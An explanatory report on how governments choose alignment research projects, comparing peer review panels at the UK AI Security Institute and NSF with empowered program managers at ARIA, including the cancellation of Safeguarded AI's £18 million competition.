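# Who should choose projects when governments fund alignment research

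## How governments fund alignment research and what has to be chosen

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, without harmful or unintended behaviour. Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and even they cannot be sure what a system will do in a situation that the training did not cover. Some alignment researchers look for training methods with more predictable results. Others try to inspect what a trained model is doing, or to keep it under control if it misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and funds research on their risks, considers today's methods "likely insufficient" for future systems. The work draws on many disciplines. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from February 2026, includes a grant to researchers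 at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training easier to forecast, and another to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study what rules and incentives could keep a deployed system in check.

AI companies and philanthropists pay for much of alignment research, and governments have joined them in the past few years. Officials, outside scientists, or people from the alignment field could choose which projects a government funds. Choosing projects involves several decisions, and the right people to make them may differ from one decision to another.

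### The five decisions

A funding program has to decide which questions it will pay for (agenda-setting), which applications deserve a close reading (screening), how good each of those is (scoring), which ones get money (final award), and whether a project already under way should continue (continuing or stopping).

Agenda-setting happens before anyone reads a proposal, and it can matter more than everything that follows. The 2023 call for proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, excluded work on securing AI systems against adversaries. In 2026 the NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced AI Forge, a program with robustness against adversaries as one of its three areas. A team working on that subject could therefore seek funding from AI Forge but would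 have been ineligible for the 2023 program, however good its idea. Different people set the scope of the two programs. The NSF ran the 2023 program in partnership with two linked philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. For AI Forge, DARPA held a workshop with eight AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from military, intelligence and other government bodies, and the participants agreed on 15 research challenges.

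Most rejections happen at screening, which gets less attention than scoring. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant fund, received more than 800 applications in its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute cut these to 101 after checking each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. Screening therefore rejected about seven in eight applicants, and more than half of those who passed it won grants. Many of the early rejections were presumably easy, but an unusual proposal that a screener misjudges never reaches the experts.

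Some programs nearly combine scoring and the final award into one decision, but the NSF separates them. Three to ten outside experts usually review a proposal, a program officer employed by the agency weighs their advice and makes a recommendation, and a division director acts on it. GovSignals, the company that runs the software for AI Forge, says on its page *About AI Forge* that a Governing Council picks the teams that may present their ideas in person and later picks the winners, while a non-profit, Riverside Research, handles the paperwork.

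Funders also have to decide whether to continue or stop a project. If researchers fail to file their reports, the NSF ordinarily holds up any later instalments and their other pending applications. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs high-risk research, went much further in November 2025. It called off a competition in its Safeguarded AI program shortly before applications closed, without needing a panel vote. According to ARIA (2025), the idea of cancelling came up in a conversation between the program's director, its technical specialist and the agency's chief technology officer.

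Governments can assign these decisions to four kinds of chooser. A peer review panel is a group of researchers from outside the funding body who score or rank proposals. A program manager is someone the agency employs for a fixed term to design a research program and to choose and stop its projects; ARIA calls this person a Programme Director. A field insider is an expert who works on alignment and so is likely to know, compete with or work beside the applicants. An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The results determine the winner, although somebody still has to write the goal and judge the entries. These categories overlap, since a panel can consist largely of field insiders and a program manager can be one.

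### Grants, contracts and prizes

How much a chooser has to predict depends on when the funder pays. With a grant, the funder pays for the work itself, before or during it, and the researcher owes an honest effort and regular reports. If the idea turns out to be wrong, the funder loses its money and the researcher loses some time.

A government can still bear most of the scientific risk when it pays in arrears. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, which awards grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The institute pays monthly, after researchers have reported on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university therefore covers the costs for a few weeks, but it can still be paid for a well-run experiment with a disappointing result, because payment depends on reporting the work.

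Under a contract, the funder buys specified work or a specified product, often in stages, and can withhold payment for what the researchers do not deliver. The research team pays for any overrun if the price is fixed, while the funder pays if it has agreed to reimburse costs. AI Forge uses contracts. Riverside Research negotiates a 12-month subcontract with each winning university, capped at $1.5 million per project in the first cycle. The team must demonstrate its results to the Governing Council at the end, and the university must release what it makes under a permissive open-source licence. But a team can deliver a demonstration on time and still have learned little about alignment, so a contract protects the funder best when the funder can describe the product beforehand.

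A government pays a prize only after somebody has met the goal. Suppose it offers £1 million for solving a problem and ten teams each spend £200,000 on it. If one succeeds, that team gains £800,000 and the other nine lose £1.8 million between them. If none succeeds, the government pays no prize money. Entrants bear the risk of failure, which keeps out people who cannot afford to lose. The government still risks describing the wrong goal and paying in full for something it did not need.

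The difficult judgement differs among the three forms of funding. A grant-maker has to forecast what a team will achieve. A prize-giver doesn't need that forecast but has to define success before anyone has seen an example of it. Whoever awards a contract usually has to do some of both.

### How much money there is

British public bodies run the two best-known programs. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £12 million increase, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropies, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer.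 The UK AI Security Institute, in *The Alignment Project*, has since called a similar program "unlikely" in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, announced in 2024, is older and larger, with £59 million in backing according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page. Much of the early money went to mathematicians and computer scientists working on how to describe a system and its surroundings precisely enough to prove that the system will behave safely. The program now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer and physical systems, and its open call is for cybersecurity. Some of the £59 million therefore pays for using AI to make other systems secure, which is related to alignment but is a separate subject.

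The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program planned to spend $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Its call for proposals is now closed. Open Philanthropy gave the agency $5 million for the program, so this program too was partly privately funded. The NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, which include work on generative AI, self-driving cars and power grids. A strict definition of alignment research would exclude several of them.

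The most recent British commitment is an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. HM Treasury announced it on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money is for research, testing AI systems and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say how much, if any, would go to outside researchers as grants, and the institute has a large technical staff to pay, so the £120 million should not be added to the grant totals.

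In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $160 million to a new non-profit, Resolution, for theoretical and experimental alignment research. In July 2025 Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* converted £15 million to $20 million and ARIA's £59 million to $79 million. At that rate, the Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and the NSF program total about $135 million, less than this one private grant. But only $108 million of the grant is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs, not on its research findings.

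The private decision was also quick, with six weeks between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. The NSF aims to answer applicants within six months of a deadline, and the Alignment Project announced its winners more than five months after its call closed on 10 September 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the public funders, which were running open competitions while Coefficient Giving was considering one organisation. Still, a government that wants to give everyone a chance to apply will find it hard to decide in anywhere near six weeks.

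### Why choosing is hard in this field

Every science funder has to bet on work that nobody has done yet. Four features of alignment make the bet harder than usual.

Alignment research is a small field. Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, calculated that Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, although it was the area's largest philanthropic funder. The Alignment Project received 800 applications, but the institute had deliberately invited mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists from outside the field. Few people have long experience of alignment, and they often have ties to one another. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is among the project's first grantees. A funder who wants reviewers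 with no ties to the applicants may have to accept reviewers who know less about the subject.

There is also no agreed measure of progress, so two competent choosers could read the same final report and disagree about whether the money was well spent. The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, and a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it would be in engineering. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor and another member of the advisory board, told the UK AI Security Institute that much research is still needed just to make the goals of alignment concrete. Funders define success differently. The NSF said it would call its program a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe and back the explanation with rigorous evidence that the systems met precise specifications. For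 Resolution, finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard also counts as a result.

AI also changes very quickly. The competition that ARIA called off would have given one non-profit £18 million, nearly a third of the program's budget, for machine-learning research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first phase funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. By the end of that phase the director expected commercial AI models to acquire many of the same abilities anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would pick no winner. He based this on the trend across the last four or five leading models. Anyone choosing alignment projects has to make this kind of guess, because a sound proposal is worth little if the next generation of models makes it unnecessary. The NSF's larger grants could run for four years, but in AI Forge the NSF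 and DARPA plan to revisit the list of research challenges every six months.

Finally, AI companies fund alignment research, employ alignment researchers and make the systems being studied. OpenAI and Anthropic help to pay for the Alignment Project, and Amazon offered it up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that is also a partner. The same companies hire from the small pool of alignment researchers and can outbid almost anyone. Resolution pays well above academic rates but does not try to match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. In the other direction, the UK AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yet the research these people fund, judge or carry out may show that a company's product is unsafe. The NSF faced a milder version of this problem in 2023 with its two philanthropic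 partners. It barred their employees from taking part in any proposal, let the partners observe the reviews, and kept the award decisions for itself. But those partners did not make the AI systems under study, and an alignment researcher may need a company's models and computing power whoever pays for the project.

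## The case for peer review panels

In peer review, several outside researchers usually read each proposal independently and write down a score and their reasons. A panel then meets to compare the better proposals and advises the official or agency that makes the award.

The National Science Board, which sets policy for the NSF, spent three years examining how the agency chooses projects. It concluded in 2025 that competition judged by experts is the best way to award research money. The Board was assessing a system it oversees, so the reasons for using panels matter more than its verdict.

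The reason for having several judges is statistical. Suppose that one reviewer's score, out of 100, typically misses a proposal's true merit by 10 points. If four reviewers err independently, their errors partly cancel and their average typically misses by only 5, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of reviewers. One person's grudge or careless reading then does an applicant much less harm. (Whether real scores say much about later success is a separate matter, which researchers have studied mostly in medicine.)

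A government also owes an explanation to taxpayers and to the applicants it turns down. If it publishes its criteria beforehand, rejected applicants can check the decision against them. The NSF sends every applicant the full text of the reviews, without the reviewers' names, and explains its decision. A private donor can fund whoever seems most promising without doing any of this.

Outside reviewers make favouritism harder too. A minister who wants to please a local university, or a company that wants gentle research about its products, would have to sway several people who do not work for the funder. And if one reviewer drops out or proves incompetent, the others can carry on. But officials pick the reviewers and decide what to do with their advice, so a determined official can still get the result he wants, though he has to overrule written reviews to do it.

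### The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced these grants at an international AI summit in Seoul. Their subject was wider than alignment. Its guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, distinguished systemic safety (protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI) from model safety (making the models themselves safer). Most alignment research is about model safety. The winning projects included work on AI in the courts, privacy and wearable devices, and AI risk training for union workers. A few came closer to alignment, such as an Oxford project on how AI systems should make hard choices and one at King's College London on whether AI agents cooperate. The program is therefore better evidence about how to run a panel than about how well panels judge alignment research.

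The UK AI Security Institute had the reviews run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 reviewers, all from outside the institute and UK Research and Innovation, cut over 300 applications to 82 in the first stage. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the 82 for merit and potential impact. Finally, the institute chose 20 projects. Each received up to £200,000, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

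| Stage | Who judged | Projects left | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | More than 150 external reviewers | 82 of over 300 | At most 27% |
| Final selection | Expert panel, then the institute | 20 of 82 | 24% |
| Whole process | | 20 of over 300 | At most 6.7% |

About one in fifteen applicants for the systemic grants won, close to the rate in the institute's later Alignment Project. More than a quarter passed the first stage, and three-quarters of those were then rejected. In the Alignment Project, only about one in eight passed the first stage. An unusual idea was therefore about twice as likely to get full consideration under the systemic grants, though less likely to win once it did.

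With so many reviewers, a proposal's score can depend on who reads it. If each application had three readers, each reviewer would have read about six of the 300. A reviewer who was given mostly weak proposals might score a decent one too generously, and a harsh reviewer could keep a good one off the shortlist. The panel reduced this problem in the second stage by judging all 82 proposals against the same criteria. For the first stage, the AI Safety Institute told applicants that it might use partial randomisation, in which chance decides some of the places on the shortlist. That makes sense near the cut-off, where a gap of a point or two may reflect only who read the proposal. When the institute announced the winners, however, it credited the shortlist to the reviewers and did not mention chance.

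The institute kept the final decision, which it would base on the panel's recommendations and the program's objectives. The outside reviewers could therefore block a project but could not guarantee it a grant. This still protects against favouritism, since a project favoured by the institute's staff would first have had to get past people who did not work there. The arrangement also suited one of the program's aims, to fund "groups we have little awareness of", because an official who hand-picks researchers can only pick those he has heard of.

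### The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

The NSF's program was closer to alignment. Its February 2023 call for proposals listed an AI system "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which is close to a definition of misalignment. It also invited work on inspecting the internal logic of trained models. Anyone who asked for more than $800,000 had to plan experiments on an actual system that uses machine learning. Researchers could apply in May 2023 and January 2024.

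Reviewers judge every NSF proposal on two criteria. Intellectual merit is its potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts are its potential to benefit society. A proposal has to do well on both. The NSF added four criteria for this program:

- **Components:** which parts of the system use machine learning, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** what safety means for the system as a whole, in plain language, and why it matters there.
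- **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique for measuring how far it is.
- **Validation:** a rigorous test of whether that technique works.

Each needed its own section, and the NSF said it would return without review any proposal that lacked one, so an applicant could not qualify by adding a paragraph about safety to a project on something else.

The program officer, a scientist or engineer, selected the reviewers. Applicants could suggest people who knew the subject and name others they wanted to avoid, but the officer did not have to follow their wishes. The reviewers' ratings were not binding either, so an officer could pass over the fifth good proposal on self-driving cars to fund the first on language models. The National Science Board officially defends expert review, but it does not want panels to have the final say. It wants program officers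 to have as much power as possible over decisions and the mix of projects.

In the first round, the NSF funded 11 projects, two more than it had planned, with an average of about $990,000 each. Two of the projects are about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard are looking for mathematical assurances that such systems will not stray from their intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois is developing ways to check and enforce safety constraints on their output. Most of the other nine deal with robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems.

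The NSF has since archived the program. In AI Forge, its newer venture in this area, the Governing Council replaces outside reviewers advising an NSF officer. According to DARPA (2026), the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a program led by DARPA in collaboration with the NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum in which companies, universities and government identify, fund and manage the research together. According to GovSignals, each university may submit only one five-page abstract per cycle. The 2023 program allowed 15 pages and set no limit per university. A large university with several good ideas now has to choose among them before anyone outside has read them.

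The NSF has also weakened its ordinary review rules. A December 2025 memo to staff cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two (NSF, 2025). If a program officer cannot get two outside reviews, an NSF employee, including that officer, may write one of them. Officers may now recommend an award without any panel discussion, and panellists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal that the officer has set aside. The agency explained that it had lost staff and had a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown. It still calls outside review a hallmark of its process.

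In the earlier example, going from three independent reviewers to two raises the typical error from 5.8 points to 7.1. The loss of independence may matter more. An officer who picks the only outside reviewer, writes the second review and then makes the recommendation has a lot of control over the result, even though a division director still has to agree.

### Can outside reviewers recognise good alignment research?

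People in the alignment field worried about this before the NSF program existed. In *Action* (January 2022), Murphy asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to help persuade the NSF to fund AI safety through a different program, the Convergence Accelerator. (Effective altruism is a movement whose donors have paid for much of the field's work.) A commenter, Larks, objected that the NSF might choose reviewers with impressive qualifications who did not understand the problem deeply, and that the grants would then go largely to academics in related fields who could present their existing research as safety work.

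Another commenter, Habryka, thought NSF involvement would probably do more harm than good. Habryka had talked to several people in the field who had accepted government money, and believed all of them regretted it because it had distorted their research. Habryka also thought funders like the NSF had derailed nanotechnology in a similar way. Habryka called the comment a "very very rough outline" and named no projects, so it is weak evidence about how often government funding does this kind of harm.

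Larks's worry is understandable because machine learning reviewers spend the rest of the year judging papers. They know that a publishable paper offers a new method, a standard test and a clear improvement. A proposal can promise all three and still reveal little about whether a more capable model would behave safely. The same reviewers might think that a project that could show a popular safety method fails is not worth funding, although the result would be valuable.

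Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve this, because averaging reduces only the errors that reviewers don't share. If reviewers each typically miss by 10 points, and half the variance in their errors comes from a shared blind spot, the average of four reviewers misses by about 7.9 points, compared with 5 if their errors were independent. The average of a hundred reviewers still misses by 7.1.

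NSF staff seem to find scientific quality easier to judge than usefulness. In a staff survey reported by the National Science Board, 96% found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% said the same of broader impacts. When weighing the two, 61% gave more weight to intellectual merit, 5% gave more to broader impacts, and about a third weighed them equally. The survey covered staff rather than outside reviewers, and all of science rather than AI specifically. But a project's value for safety depends partly on its benefit to society, which is the criterion respondents found harder to assess.

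The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program partly fits Larks's prediction, because most of the researchers it funded were academics in related fields. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) records that they came from control theory, from the study of machines run by software, or from formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. It doesn't follow that they merely relabelled old work, or that the reviewers misjudged anything. The program grew out of concern about autonomous machines, and the NSF asked applicants for precise specifications backed by rigorous evidence, which people in formal methods are trained to provide. The NSF also keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers rejected better alignment proposals or never received any. The workshop's organisers did see a gap,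 and they invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models to join the grant holders.

Murphy replied to the critics by suggesting that the NSF could restrict its grants to a concrete subject, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Reviewers would then have to judge only whether the work was good, because the people who wrote the call for proposals would already have decided what was relevant. This would help with relabelling, though it relies on those people to pick the right subject.

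The NSF's call used a broader rule, excluding projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, welcomed this as a ban on research that makes AI much more capable. One commenter thought the rule excluded only projects that made a system safer by making it less incompetent, so a tool for understanding models could still qualify even if it was more useful for building stronger ones. This narrower reading fits the wording better. Reviewers who used the broader reading would have rejected different proposals, so a published criterion helps only if the people applying it agree on what it means.

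Funders can also change how much each criterion counts. Canada's AI Safety Institute does this in its research program, which CIFAR runs with C$27 million from the government. The program spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). That October, it invited researchers in the social sciences and humanities to apply for up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years, with alignment among the eligible subjects. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) lists the five criteria that the program's Research Council and outside experts would use to judge proposals, and the weight of each. The table applies those weights to two invented proposals, scored out of 10. Proposal A comes from a famous team with a safe plan, and Proposal B from a less established team working on a more important problem.

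| Criterion | Weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% | 4 | 9 |
| Originality and significance | 25% | 8 | 7 |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% | 10 | 5 |
| Feasibility | 15% | 9 | 6 |
| Range of disciplines in the team | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| **Score with CIFAR's weights** | | **6.75** | **7.05** |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **7.2** | **6.4** |

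Proposal B wins with CIFAR's weights but would lose clearly if all five criteria counted equally. The weights help B only if the reviewers can see that it deserves a 9 for impact. If they give it a 6, Proposal A wins with either set of weights.

The choice of reviewers matters at least as much as the criteria. The Canadian council includes Sheila McIlraith, an AI researcher at the Vector Institute, and Joel Martin, the chief science officer of the National Research Council, according to CIFAR (2025). It is a standing body, and grant holders must present their findings at one of its regular meetings, so its members can learn how their choices turned out. Reviewers recruited for a single round may never find out. In the United States, the National Science Board wants the NSF to recruit more reviewers from industry. For alignment research, this would bring in people who work with the most advanced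 models, although some would have a commercial stake in the findings.

One well-informed reviewer may not be enough to get a proposal funded. Suppose three general machine learning researchers give a proposal 60 out of 100 and an alignment researcher gives it 95. The average is just under 69, so the proposal fails if the cut-off is 75. The alignment researcher would have to persuade the others when the panel meets, or a program officer would have to notice the disagreement and ask about it. The NSF's new rules make it less likely that the alignment researcher can persuade the others, because an officer may now skip the meeting.

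Even a well-chosen panel can pick only from the proposals it receives. Another forum post, *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, argues that governments will soon spend much more on AI safety without knowing what to fund. It urges safety researchers to apply early, because the first proposals governments approve will shape what they look for, and serious alignment research will seem odd to them if it arrives late. But applying takes a lot of time. The post cites a study of American astronomers and psychologists in which the average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators 55, or more than four working weeks in all. Some private funders of alignment research accept two-page proposals. The UK's systemic grants reduced this burden a little by asking for only an approximate budget at first, and for a detailed one from the 82 applicants who reached the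 panel.

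## The case for empowered program managers

Unlike a panel, a program manager can notice that nobody has proposed an important piece of work, find people who could do it, and pay them to try. This way of funding research began at DARPA, which the US government set up in 1958. Its managers are scientists and engineers who usually stay for three to five years. Britain modeled ARIA partly on DARPA.

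### How the DARPA model works

The manager starts with a thesis that some new capability has come within reach and that a particular set of projects could produce it. If the agency's leaders approve, the manager writes the calls for proposals, takes advice from reviewers and picks the projects.

The projects in a research program have to fit together. About a decade ago, researchers in a DARPA program called HACMS used mathematical proofs to rule out certain flaws in the software of military vehicles. ARIA, whose chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, created HACMS, reports that the proven components held up under sustained attack by testers, even on a manned helicopter. A program like that needs people who can prove things about software, someone who can provide a helicopter, and someone who will try to hack it. A panel that funded the highest-scoring proposals might have paid for several excellent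 proof tools but no helicopter to test them on.

Sometimes a good portfolio leaves out the best individual proposals. Suppose the top three in a competition each have a 30% chance of success, but all rely on the same method and will succeed or fail together. Funding all three gives a 30% chance that at least one works. Funding three weaker proposals that use unrelated methods, each with a 25% chance, gives a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³). A panel could do this calculation too, but panels usually score proposals one at a time.

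Managers also set milestones and can stop a project that misses them. Suppose a manager has £20 million, and each project costs £1 million a year for two years. The manager could fund ten projects to the end, or start 15, drop ten after a year and finish the five most promising. The second plan tests five more ideas for the same money, but it is worthwhile only if the manager can tell from the first year's results which projects are promising.

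In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues trace the model's logic to flexible administration and to program directors' authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively. They think the model suits research with a practical mission, on a technology near the bottom of its S-curve, in a field where the existing system of innovation works badly, but they do not recommend it for all of science. An S-curve is the typical path of a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Near the bottom, reviewers have few past results to judge by, and a manager with a good idea can change what a whole field works on.

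Alignment fits much of this description. Its methods are immature, and a company that pays for safety research may help its competitors as much as itself. But milestones are harder to set, because alignment has no agreed measure of progress comparable to testing whether a helicopter's software resists hackers. A manager therefore has to rely heavily on personal judgement when deciding which projects to stop. If the manager's view of the field is wrong, the error affects every project in the program. Economists have tested whether managers use their freedom to back bolder work, mostly by studying ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA.

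### Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and once worked at Twitter. ARIA published his thesis in early 2024. He wanted to show that critical industries could use very capable AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, and he hoped success would build agreement that nobody should deploy powerful AI without such guarantees.

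An electricity grid shows how this would work. Engineers, helped by AI, would write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of safety, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. A powerful AI system, sealed off from the outside world, would then design software to run the grid and prove that it stays within the limit. A separate checker would verify the proof. If verification failed, a backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over. ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. Engineers wouldn't have to trust the powerful AI, because they would use only software with a valid proof, though the proof would be only as reliable as their model of the grid.

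ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: tooling (at first called scaffolding), machine learning and applications. It issued separate calls for different parts of the work. ARIA gave a budget for the theory behind the tools, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed the call for the software and its interfaces. The notice for the applications area appeared on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site.

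| Part of the program | What ARIA wanted | Original plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | Mathematical languages for describing systems and what makes them safe | Up to £3.5 million in the first year, for 10 to 16 awards |
| Tooling: software and interfaces | Programs that store models and check proofs, and ways for people to work with them | £14.2 million for 3 to 6 teams, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue |
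| Machine learning | AI that helps to write the models, finds proofs and trains controllers | £18 million for one non-profit |
| Applications | Trials in fields such as energy and supply chains | Two phases, with 2 to 4 groups reaching the second |

ARIA also invited social scientists and lawyers to study how society should decide which risks are acceptable. It funded 22 projects in theory research, far more than it had planned. By November 2025 ARIA had marked seven of them as closed, without saying whether they had finished or Dalrymple had stopped them.

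Each area relied on the others. ARIA planned for the machine learning organisation to approve the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and to take over maintaining their code in 2027. The rest of the program therefore depended on the £18 million award, its largest single grant.

### The £18 million competition

ARIA opened the first stage in April 2025. Teams submitted four-page applications, and ARIA set aside £1 million for up to five of them to write full proposals, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff. In late June it opened the main competition, with a deadline of 1 October, to everyone, including teams it had not funded in the first stage.

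The winner had to be a British non-profit. ARIA excluded companies and universities because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, although either could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board. Because the research might produce AI that criminals or hostile states could misuse, ARIA wanted security strong enough to prevent leaks and directors with a duty to humanity.

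ARIA judged applicants on four criteria: the team's ability to do the research, the soundness of its organisation, its motivation and fit, and the benefit to the UK. Applicants had up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 pages for nine questions about the organisation, including its legal form, its board and how it would make money. They also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders if they won.

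ARIA (2024) says it expects good proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others, and it does not add up or average reviewers' scores or turn them into a ranking. An ARIA director can therefore back a brilliant plan from an unproven team, which might lose under a weighted formula like CIFAR's. ARIA required at least two technical reviewers besides Dalrymple for the £18 million award, one fewer than for the £1 million first stage. The reviewers could advise him but not advance or reject anyone. Dalrymple would then have had to defend his choice at a selection meeting and get the chief executive's approval.

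ARIA stopped the competition before choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he had told Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and Antony Rowstron, the agency's chief technology officer, that he would probably choose nobody. It had not occurred to him that ARIA could pull out so close to the deadline, but Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, when they called him. The published deadline was 1 October, so these conversations probably took place in September, about two months before the interview was published.

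His reason was that commercial models would soon have many of the same abilities anyway. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He thought ARIA would do more good by building better tools for those commercial models to use.

### A new director and a new thesis

ARIA later canceled the second phase of the applications area too. It let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few. This time it gave a broader reason, that rapid advances in AI had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous systems openly available. A gatekeeper protects society much less if anyone can use a similar model without one.

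Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run Safeguarded AI since before its launch, succeeded him. In May 2026 she published a second version of the thesis, which moved the £18 million into tooling. She also considered a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so she dropped that hope and aimed instead to make society more resilient.

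AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and people's ability to check it has not kept pace. Ammann therefore wants fleets of agents to write proofs along with the code, so that people can concentrate on whether the specification is right. Her first applications are in cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier and where, as Dalrymple noted, researchers can find out quickly whether something works. Before he stepped down, Dalrymple suggested a provably secure firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

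The cybersecurity call was open until 1 July 2026, according to ARIA, and had two tracks. "Blue teams" would build and verify important software, and a "red team" would attack it. ARIA chose eight projects and gave them £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has since opened a rolling call, which it reviews every quarter, for blue teams that will work in eight-week cycles. It warns applicants that it may make no awards in a given quarter, and may pause the call or close it early.

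One of the cancelled machine learning organisation's jobs was to maintain the code, and Ammann's thesis lists the long-term maintenance of the program's open-source tools among the problems still to solve. Under the thesis, the program also depends on alignment research done elsewhere. Ammann writes that the help her teams can get from AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she leaves open whether leading models will remain steerable through 2030. A government that had funded Safeguarded AI to make powerful models safe would now have a program that assumes others will make good progress on that problem.

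Ammann may no longer be in charge. ARIA listed her as Programme Director in June 2026, but by early December the program's team list no longer included her, though it still included Dalrymple. ARIA may have stopped listing directors there, since it still displayed the announcement of her appointment.

### Was ARIA right to stop?

The case for stopping is strong if Dalrymple's forecast was right, and events since then support the forecast. Ammann cites a test published in April 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Epoch AI estimated that a human engineer would have needed two to 17 weeks. A non-profit that won the £18 million would have been recruiting staff while commercial models were making this kind of progress. Stopping did not return any money to taxpayers, so ARIA's gain was the difference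 between what better tools will achieve and what the non-profit would have achieved.

A review panel would have found it hard to do the same. Officials ask a panel which proposals are best. It can answer that none is good enough, but it usually has no authority to say that the question has become obsolete and the money should go to another part of the program.

The applicants have good reason to complain, though. Five funded teams of one or two people each would have spent 17 to 35 person-months on their proposals. ARIA paid for that work, but any team that entered at the second stage paid for its own. The deadline was so close that most teams had presumably written most of their 30 to 50 pages. They can reuse a research plan, but 40 pages on the board and legal form of a new organisation are of little use without the grant to found it. ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody,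 but the reason it gave was that it might not have enough confidence in any of the teams. Applicants could not have guessed from this that ARIA would abandon the subject. Good researchers may now hesitate to spend a summer on its next large competition.

ARIA also gave up useful evidence. One of its technical questions asked applicants to predict how their results would develop over two years, taking into account the general improvement of AI. Another asked them to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do. Dalrymple based his decision on these same issues, and within days he could have read several teams' answers. He would have had to discount the applicants' forecasts, since they had an interest in predicting that their own work would matter, but he could have discounted their measurements of existing tools less. ARIA had planned to announce its choice on 17 November, less than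 seven weeks after the deadline, so considering the applications would not have taken long.

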